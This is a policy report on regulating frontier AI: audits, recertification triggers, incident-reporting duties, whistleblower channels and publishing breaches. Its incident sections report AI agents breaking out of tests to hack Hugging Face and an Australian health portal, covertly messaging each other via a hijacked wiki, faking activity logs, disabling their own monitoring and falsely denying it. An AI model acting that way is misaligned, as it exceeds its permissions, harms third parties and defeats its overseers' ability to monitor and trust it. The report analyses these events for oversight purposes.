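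Congress tightened the delegation system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects for this work. These employees can talk directly to FAA specialists, and managers who interfere with them can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA has to review the main safety assumptions behind a new kind of feature before delegating work on it. Separately, the agency stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and let it issue some again only in September 2025.

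The reforms have not removed the conflict of interest. In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through employees' pay. The researchers in Gujarat, by contrast, had changed how auditors were paid.

### What an auditor measures against

SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, professional bodies have spent decades working out what that means. Frontier AI safety has no equally settled rules, so two honest auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim to have complied.

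Accountants have general rules for checking claims that are not about money, and these require reasonably objective and measurable criteria. Larkfield's promise of five specialists for two weeks would qualify. A promise of "appropriate" testing might not, and the auditor would first have to agree with Larkfield on what the word meant, which would give the company another chance to choose the standard it is judged by.

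A precise promise can also be too weak. If Larkfield's framework promised only one afternoon of break-in testing and its specialists carried it out, the auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied, even if the model could break into a bank. SB 315 calls for auditors to recommend ways to improve compliance, but not to assess whether the framework's danger thresholds are safe. The accord has a similar gap, because controls can operate as intended and still be inadequate.

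Existing standards only partly fill this gap. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, and private bodies certify companies against it. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. Certification can show that a company has an orderly process for assessing risks, but the standard does not limit how dangerous a model may be.

Researchers have proposed audits designed for frontier developers. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety framework, with options ranging from a minimal review to a comprehensive one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit, in which auditors would verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against outside standards.

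Brundage and colleagues also propose four "AI assurance levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest involves continuous checks that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

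Financial auditors distinguish between two levels of assurance. For "reasonable assurance", an auditor gathers enough evidence to state that a claim is correct. For "limited assurance", the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong. SB 315 does not specify either level. Illinois could at least require each report to state which one it provides, so that readers would not mistake a light review for a thorough one.

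Labels of this kind describe how thoroughly the auditor checked a model, and somebody still has to decide how safe the model must be. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, according to Mascellino. They know more about testing frontier models than almost anyone else, but the standards would apply to them, so they would probably prefer ones they already meet. A government could use their work as a draft and set its own minimum standard for the most dangerous capabilities.

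Auditors can judge adequacy if their instructions allow it, as METR did in its review of Anthropic's risk report. METR suggested that the company's models might have crossed an early warning threshold. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures would have had no reason to raise this.

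## When an approved model must be certified again

Developers keep changing their models after an audit, and users find new ways to misuse them. Lawmakers who rely on assessments must therefore decide when a developer needs recertification, a new assessment of something already approved.

A law can require recertification after a set time, when the product changes, or when new evidence of danger appears. An expiry date is the easiest of these to enforce, because anyone can read it. But if Larkfield, an invented developer, passed an assessment in January and gave its model control of customers' bank accounts in February, the January certificate would still be valid until it expired. Assessors would also spend time re-examining products that had not changed.

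A rule requiring recertification after a change would apply to Larkfield in February, as long as somebody outside the company heard about the change. The developer often decides whether a change is large enough to count, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. The rule also doesn't cover a model that becomes more dangerous without changing, perhaps because users have learned to get around its safeguards.

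Requiring recertification after new evidence, such as an incident or a published way of defeating safeguards, covers that case, but the evidence may arrive too late, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. A developer may also avoid running tests if a bad result would require another assessment.

### High-risk AI systems in the EU

EU law uses all three triggers, but applies them to "high-risk AI systems" rather than frontier models. These are finished systems that either have a use listed in the AI Act, such as screening job applicants, or serve as safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Before selling one, the developer needs a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the legal requirements.

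Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers do this check themselves for most of the listed uses, including hiring and education. Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise they must hire a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to certify products. AI inside medical devices and similar products goes through the product's certification procedure.

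In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and Deu criticize this reliance on older product laws. They argue that it leads to a classification that does not adequately consider AI's specific risks, and they question whether several of the procedures suit AI systems.

None of these duties applies yet. In July the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

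A system on the market by the law's start date is exempt until the developer significantly changes its design. A company could put a hiring tool on sale in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without any assessment. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to keep an old design even when changing it would make the system safer.

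**Expiry.** The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a notified body's certificate to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for listed uses. The developer can extend it by up to the same period after a reassessment. A self-assessment produces no such certificate, and the Act sets no expiry date for it. An unchanged hiring tool could therefore rely on one self-assessment for ten years.

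Every high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, this includes a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, and a change in the system's purpose. If a notified body certified a biometric system, the developer must tell that body about such a change in advance. The body may decide that a supplement to the certificate is enough, without a full reassessment.

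The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Exam-marking software, for example, could keep adapting to pupils' handwriting without being certified again if the developer had planned for this and covered it in the first assessment. It is less clear whether the exception applies when a developer retrains its software and releases a new version. That developer may still avoid recertification, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes planned in the first assessment.

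If new evidence leads a notified body to find that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the developer fixes the problem by a deadline. The notified body has to give reasons, and the developer can appeal. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*, the notified body must also inform the national authority that oversees it. But the developer usually chooses and pays the notified body, so the body has the same conflict of interest as a private auditor.

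The July amendments gave the AI Office responsibility for some outside assessments, mainly of biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission will delegate the work to notified bodies, and the developer will pay them directly. If Larkfield built a face-recognition service on its own model, a notified body might have to certify the service, but nobody would have to certify the model.

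### What frontier developers do instead

The EU, California, New York and Illinois do not require frontier models to be certified. Developers assess their own models and can release them without waiting for approval. They review their safety frameworks and update their reports on each model instead of recertifying it.

The most detailed European rules are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which most large developers have signed. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer to reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that its staff are not following it. A serious incident at another company involving a similar model can be such a reason.

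The yearly review must list each time the developer departed from its framework and explain why. Larkfield would have to record that it had skipped its promised network break-in test, and the AI Office could demand that record. A company could leave the skipped test out of the review, but it would then have a false document in its files.

Developers must also keep a model report, which explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They update it every six months for their most capable models, and whenever something materially undermines the explanation, such as further training, access to new tools, an incident, or a better method of testing. If developers change a model deliberately, they must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the new version, though they can reuse any parts of the old assessment that are still valid.

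A developer need not complete the six-month update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code's criteria. The exception for unchanged models weakens the rule, because regular reviews are most useful for finding dangers that come from outside the model. Without the update, the developer must still respond to new evidence, but only to evidence it notices.

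A developer has five business days after confirming an updated report to send it to the AI Office. The office can allow another 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. Customers may therefore be using a changed model before officials have seen the full assessment.

California's SB 53 relies more on the developer's judgement. Its yearly review covers only the framework, and the law sets no date for retesting an unchanged model. When a smaller developer substantially modifies a model, its public report needs only the basic facts listed in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A change that made the model more dangerous might not show up in that report.

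California also requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. According to the California Legislature, they do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This is California's only review that does not depend on a release or the framework's yearly date.

| What the rules cover | Elapsed time | Change | New evidence | Source |
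|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system with a notified body's certificate | Expires after at most four or five years | New assessment after a substantial modification | The notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate | European Commission |
| High-risk system that the developer assesses | No expiry | New self-assessment after a substantial modification | No certificate to suspend, though authorities can order corrections | European Commission |
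| Frontier model under the EU code | Framework every 12 months; report every six months for the most capable models | Full assessment before release of a materially changed model | Report update after an incident, a near miss or a better test | Samwald and colleagues |
| Frontier model under SB 53 | Framework every year | New report for a substantially modified model | No separate duty to update the report | National Law Review |

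### Where a queue would form

Self-assessment avoids a queue for outside assessors. If the law required outside assessment, the length of the queue would depend heavily on what triggers recertification.

Suppose Larkfield finishes a changed model every two months, and an outside team takes three months to assess one. Over four years, Larkfield produces 24 changed versions, and one team has 48 months to assess them. For the table, suppose also that new evidence of danger appears twice.

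| Trigger | Full assessments in four years | Months of work for one team |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate lasting four years | 1 | 3 |
| Certificate lasting one year | 4 | 12 |
| New evidence | 2 | 6 |
| Every change | 24 | 72 |
| A capability threshold | 6 | 18 |

If every change needs an assessment, the team falls behind almost immediately. After four years it has finished 15 assessments and is working on another, with eight versions waiting. The last version would get its result 26 months after Larkfield submitted it.

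A second team would clear the queue, but each version would still reach customers three months late, and by then Larkfield would have finished the next one. If five developers worked at this pace, regulators would need at least eight teams, all capable of testing a frontier model. Larkfield could submit several changes together, but that would also delay safety improvements.

Yearly certificates would need far less work, but between assessments Larkfield would release several versions that nobody outside the company had checked. New evidence can affect every developer at once. If someone published a method that defeated the safeguards on all five developers' models, a single team would need 15 months to assess them. Regulators would have to decide whether the models could stay on sale in the meantime.

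A capability threshold would reserve full assessments for versions that have become much more capable. Suppose each new version scores three points higher on a short break-in test, and a rise of ten points triggers a full assessment. After four changes the score would have risen 12 points, so Larkfield would need a full assessment after every fourth change, or six in four years. Two teams could just about handle five developers like Larkfield.

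Each new version has to be compared with the last one that had a full assessment. If Larkfield compared each version only with the one before, it would never reach the threshold, even though its score would rise by 72 points over the four years.

A threshold based on test scores would still miss some dangerous changes. Larkfield could remove a safeguard or give the model new tools without changing its score, and some models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The rule would therefore also have to cover weaker safeguards and wider access. Somebody would also need to check a sample of the short tests, because Larkfield would save three months by reporting a low score.

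A threshold based only on training computation is simpler but may cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code assumed that its safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the EU's computing threshold within a few years. They suggested that the Commission also consider measures of capability.

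### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has another way to handle frequent updates. A device maker generally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to finish the most common type of review in 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. That is too slow for a company that wants to retrain its software every few months.

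In December 2022, Congress authorised the FDA to approve some changes before a company makes them, through a "predetermined change control plan". The agency published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices two years later. A company selling software that finds bleeding on brain scans might use one like this:

1. **List the changes.** The company says it wants to retrain the software on images from two more brands of scanner.
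2. **Write the test protocol.** It specifies the data, the training method and the pass marks. The new version might have to find at least 95% of bleeds, with no more false alarms than the old one. The protocol also covers how the company will release the update and tell hospitals.
3. **Assess the risks.** It explains what could go wrong with each change, and with the changes in combination, and how the tests would catch it.
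4. **Get the plan approved.** The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and can ask the company to narrow it.
5. **Make the change and test it.** If the new version passes, the company can release it without another FDA review, but it must keep records of the work.
6. **Return to the FDA for anything else.** If the version fails, the company cannot release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan, such as looking for tumours as well, needs its own review.

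Frontier developers could use such a plan for routine changes. If a plan covered 18 of Larkfield's 24 versions, only six would need an outside assessment. The plan would also make it easier to prove that Larkfield had skipped a test, because the company could not change the required tests or pass marks without the regulator's approval.

Such a plan would work less well for a major training run. The FDA expects a plan to cover a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, and a brain-scan program has one narrow purpose. Frontier developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, so they cannot list every test needed beforehand. A plan might safely cover a faster version or a new language, but a new generation of models would still need a full assessment.

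### Licences that developers would have to renew

Stricter proposals would require a company to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing framework in 2023. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes several versions, including a single licence that a developer would get before training and keep only by meeting continuing requirements. Smith recommends evaluating a model at regular intervals during training and again before release, then testing it continuously afterwards.

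*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the advocacy group ControlAI, sets out separate licences for training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, running a large data centre, and building applications on a licensed model. Regulators would check modified models, but they would automatically approve an application similar to one already licensed if it involved no significant increase in capability. Much of their workload would then depend on how they defined "significant".

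Neither proposal sets an expiry date for licences. To withdraw a permanent licence, the regulator would normally have to show that the model had become unsafe. A fixed term would shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to show at each renewal that the model was still safe. This would help a regulator that knew much less than the company, but the term would have to be short. American nuclear plants receive initial licences for up to 40 years, which would be far too long for a product that changes every two months.

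The most obvious objection to licences is that a slow regulator could delay useful products and fixes to existing ones. If Larkfield discovered that its model was helping people break into hospitals, a three-month wait for permission to release the fix would make the public less safe. A licensing law should let developers release urgent safety fixes immediately and have them assessed afterwards.

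Smith warns that excessive burdens could also entrench a few powerful companies. Large firms can more easily afford an assessment that costs everyone the same, and an established firm could keep selling its licensed model while a new rival waited for a licence. High thresholds would spare most small companies, since few of them train frontier models. But ControlAI's application licence would also cover companies that only build on someone else's model, so the automatic approvals would have to be quick and cheap.

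Renewal works worst for models whose weights are public. As Smith notes, anyone can download and modify such a model. If its licence expired, the developer could stop distributing it but could not recall copies already downloaded. The developer also would not know about most later changes, so it could not report them for reassessment.

For these models, the assessment before release would matter far more than any renewal. Assessors would have to test the model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. After release, a regulator could still limit large-scale use by stopping licensed data centres from offering a dangerous model to customers, but people could continue to run it on their own computers.

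## Reporting incidents and breaches to the authorities

A rule that requires a new assessment after an incident works only if somebody reports the incident to the authorities. California, New York and the EU all require developers to report the worst incidents, but each defines these differently. OpenAI informed the European Commission about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, while California officials concluded that their law did not require a report.

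None of these duties covers an ordinary compliance failure, such as when Larkfield, the invented developer, skipped the network break-in test. Officials would need to hear about that failure from an employee or an auditor.

### The reporting duties compared

A report under SB 53 can be very short. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it gives the date, a plain description of the event, why the event qualifies for reporting, and whether it involved a model used internally.

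Developers that signed the EU's code of practice promise to report much more. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires them to describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events and their own response, and later to add an analysis of the root cause. The European Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), lists several kinds of harm but does not mention hacking.

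| Rules | What is reportable | Deadline | Recipient | What stays confidential | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer, outside a test designed to provoke it | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, the police or another suitable authority | The reports, which are exempt from public records requests | AGORA |
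| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Department of Financial Services | At least trade secrets and details that would endanger safety, which state agencies may withhold | Fisher Phillips; Davis Polk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Trade secrets and other confidential information | DLA Piper |
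| EU code of practice | The same harms, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | As under Article 55 | As under Article 55 | *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* |

The event that starts a reporting period can matter more than the period's length. New York's 72 hours begin only when the developer has determined that an incident occurred, so a slow internal investigation postpones the deadline. The EU code's period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and the code also covers links that the developer only suspects with reasonable likelihood. Under the code, the developer must then update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

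The code leaves unclear whether developers must report a hack that causes no serious harm. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but its glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions wherever the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that, under the Act's definition, a breach that caused no serious harm is not a "serious incident". The Commission could reply that the developer accepted that cyberattacks are reportable when it signed the code, which lists them among reportable events.

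California's lawmakers chose a narrow definition of the critical safety incidents that companies must report. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that they weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. SB 53's section on company reports counts the theft of model weights only if it causes death or injury, whereas its section on whistleblowers still counts theft that damages property.

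SB 1047, the earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would instead have defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

### Who knew what, and when

In four cases that came to light in 2026, AI agents entered computer systems or took over a website without permission.

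The Hugging Face case shows how long a developer can have evidence of a problem without recognising it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team saw agents accessing the internet without permission around the end of May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided to let the test continue.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help, according to KQED, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. It had asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that the company had already done so because the attackers had used them (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI publicly admitted its role the next day (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026).

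A 15-day reporting period that started on 20 July would have ended on 4 August. If it had started when staff first saw the unauthorised internet access, it would have ended in mid-June, weeks before the attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their hacking incidents before the public knew, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI was slower to disclose two other cases. In one, its agents occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages, writing about 18,000 posts. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before the company said anything publicly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

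In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When an authority knew | When the public knew | Source |
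|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before it spoke publicly | The Commission has a report but will not say when it arrived | Early September; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | The Next Web |
| OpenAI agent in the Australian Medicare portal | June | By September | Australian government: September | By October | Information Age |
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | July | Warning signs from late May; its own responsibility on 20 July | Commission: before OpenAI's announcement | Attack: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July | Willison; Foo |
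| Anthropic models in three organisations | During cybersecurity tests | By 30 July | Commission: before Anthropic's announcement | 30 July | Foo |

### Which cases the law covered

At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

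The legal research group LawAI agrees that three of SB 53's four categories do not apply to the attack. It considers the remaining one, deception, possible but doubtful, because every part of the definition has to fit:

- **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** This may have happened. METR's investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.
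- **It did so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour.** OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack, and one could argue that it was not trying to provoke deception.
- **The deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest part to show, because SB 53 reserves the term for mass casualties or enormous damage. OpenAI could say that its agents were only trying to pass a test. A critic could reply that agents able to break into real companies unaided could do the same to a hospital or a power grid.

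The other three cases are even less clearly reportable in California, since nobody appears to have suffered physical harm and there is less public evidence that the models deceived their developers. The RAISE Act will probably produce similar results in New York, because lawmakers aligned its key definitions with California's and its shorter deadline applies only to events that meet those definitions.

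The legal scholar Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the EU AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Recital 115 of the Act supports his view because it covers serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model.

The developers' main counterargument, which they could also raise in a formal EU case, concerns unreleased models. OpenAI says that a research model used only inside the company was responsible for much of the attack, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

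OpenAI filed a report on the German wiki, but it is unclear which duty it was fulfilling. As The Next Web points out, the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. If taking over the wiki counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day deadline applied, and a company whose leaders had known for weeks might well have missed it. Outsiders cannot check this because the Commission has not said when the report was filed.

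The Australian breach exposes a geographical gap, because access to Australian health records might not break any EU duty that protects fundamental rights. The code's reference to cybersecurity breaches, however, has no geographical limit. According to Herbosch, OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach, and it did not report another incident in May involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. He thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

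A report to California might not have helped Australia either. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a developer to tell the victim, although data protection laws sometimes do.

### The cases OpenAI chose to publish

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but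 admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

The false denial comes closer to SB 53's deception category than the attack on Hugging Face does, because it concerned the developer's own monitoring and apparently happened during ordinary work. But the agent seems to have lied after weakening the monitoring, while the law covers deception used to subvert it. The state would also have to show that catastrophic risk had increased.

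Voluntary disclosure gives outsiders information that no authority could have demanded as an incident report. Other developers can check their own agents for the same fault, and legislators can see what their definitions of an incident don't cover.

The weakness of OpenAI's public incident list is that the company chooses what to include. If California's figures are right, OpenAI left out more than 50 known incidents, and outsiders cannot tell from the published ones whether those were trivial. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) makes the same point about the industry, where companies decide how, when and what to report.

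OpenAI also limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the two groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An enforcement agency would most want answers to those questions.

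In September, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such events within weeks. The framework would be most useful if it committed the company to publishing every event of a defined type, including harmless ones. Readers could then tell whether a drop in reported cases meant safer agents or fewer disclosures.

### Channels that do not depend on the company

SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At Larkfield, the specialists who should have run the break-in test would qualify. An engineer on another team who noticed the empty test log might not, and an outside contractor probably would not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported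 that late amendments had narrowed the group of people protected.

The engineer would still have some protection. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report a suspected violation of any law to a government agency, and SB 53 leaves it intact. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, the engineer could report the skipped test as a violation. Employees outside the covered group are less protected if they report a danger that breaks no law, such as when Larkfield follows its framework but the framework allows far too much risk.

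Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' incident reports. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give those who do monthly updates.

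The European Commission has set up confidential channels for employees and users, according to JURIST. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August, protects a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. But it may offer little protection to an engineer in San Francisco whose employer, contract and local courts are American. Signatories of the EU code can also cite a policy against retaliation as evidence of a healthy safety culture, but this is only one of several examples the code lists.

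Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office if they set out the facts and the rules they think the developer broke. They may notice that a model behaves differently from how its documentation describes. But they cannot see the developer's internal tests, and they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they rely on.

Under the code, developers also tell users and other outsiders how to report serious incidents, and they search police reports, news and social media for incidents. In California, anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

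That choice may be a mistake. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and outside researchers found the occupied wiki. An agency that has to prioritise should make reports from victims with technical evidence among the first it handles.

### Late, defensive and trivial reports

Opponents of heavy reporting duties can argue that these duties add paperwork without adding knowledge, because companies that fear a fine for staying silent may report everything. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, showed how this could happen in banking, where high fines for failing to report a suspicious transaction lead banks to report so many harmless ones that investigators struggle to find the important cases.

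The EU's data protection law introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches. In September 2018, Britain's deputy information commissioner said his office was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and that roughly a third came from organisations that decided, after talking to his staff, that their breach did not need reporting.

The volume of reports is a much smaller problem with so few frontier developers. If OpenAI had reported all of its 80 or so incidents, a couple of analysts could have read them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) points out that California has to decide how to sort the reports it receives, but also says that the state needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. At the moment, getting too few reports seems a bigger danger than getting too many.

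The objection is stronger for late and defensive reports. A company's lawyers know that a prosecutor may read whatever the company files, so they have reason to wait until the facts are certain and then disclose as little as possible. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that whether this will hold in practice is not yet clear. Even if it does, the Commission can use the facts in a report to decide what to investigate.

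Aviation deals with this problem by separating two kinds of report. American operators must notify accident investigators of a crash immediately. For less serious events, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

The system was created after a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn TWA's, and a warning might have prevented the crash. The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, then handed it to NASA because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

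NASA removes names from reports before sharing their contents, and the FAA generally cannot use a report to punish its author. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can still avoid a fine or suspension. This applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident, and if the pilot had not broken the rules in the previous five years. Even then, the FAA can put the violation on record.

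People in aviation clearly trust the system, which receives around 100,000 reports a year. Its effect on flight safety is harder to judge, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. NASA also warns that the reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, since people choose whether to send them and NASA does not verify most of them.

The aviation system supports a confidential channel for near misses, but not weaker duties for companies. The system protects the person who reports, while the airline remains responsible for accidents. An AI version could let an OpenAI engineer describe an ignored alert to a technical body with no power to fine anyone, and OpenAI would still have to report any serious incident that followed. The technical body could then warn other developers about the problem. TWA received no such warning before its 1974 crash.

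Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but a report of an unusual event in a training run could point to one company and perhaps to a team of ten. AI engineers also have no licence for a regulator to suspend. They are more likely to fear losing their jobs or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so a promise of leniency from the state would not be enough. SB 53 overrides such agreements only when a covered employee reports a violation or a substantial catastrophic danger. An engineer who saw agents leaving each other messages in May might reasonably have thought this was neither a violation nor a danger of that kind.

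## Publishing compliance failures

An authority that finds a breach can keep the matter between itself and the developer or make it public. Publishing breaches costs little and can support enforcement in four ways.

An offender can lose customers, investors or staff when its compliance failure is published. If people learned that Larkfield, the invented developer, had released a model without its promised network break-in test, a hospital might buy from a rival and some of Larkfield's engineers might leave. Publicity also warns other firms, which may check their own test records before an inspector does. It helps outsiders spot further breaches, because a researcher who knows that Larkfield skipped one test has a reason to ask about the others. Publication also lets outsiders see whether the authority acts on the failures it knows about.

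Some of these effects may have followed OpenAI's admission in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, though they may have had other reasons for doing so. The publicity also led a coalition of state attorneys general to write to OpenAI, arguing that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

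### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The strongest evidence that publicity works comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety. In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the rest. It sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

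In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used this cutoff as a natural experiment to measure how a press release about one workplace affected others nearby. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the first. OSHA had not announced the rule, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below the cutoff.

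After OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued a press release about violations at one workplace, others in the same industry within five kilometres went on to have 73% fewer violations, according to Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020). Earlier research had found that a typical inspection led to 48% fewer violations at the inspected workplace. The effect of a press release weakened with distance but was still present up to 50 kilometres away, and injuries and deaths at work also fell, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Each press release affected so many workplaces that Johnson estimated OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

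The study does not show that press releases could replace inspections. Inspectors had found the violations described in every release, and the study covers only cases with large penalties.

The effect also depended on the strength of unions. After a press release about a neighbour, workplaces improved substantially where unions were strong and not at all where they were weak. Workers probably used the publicity to demand safer conditions where they had the bargaining power to do so. Johnson's 2022 slides, also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, add that the effect was larger in areas with robust local newspapers.

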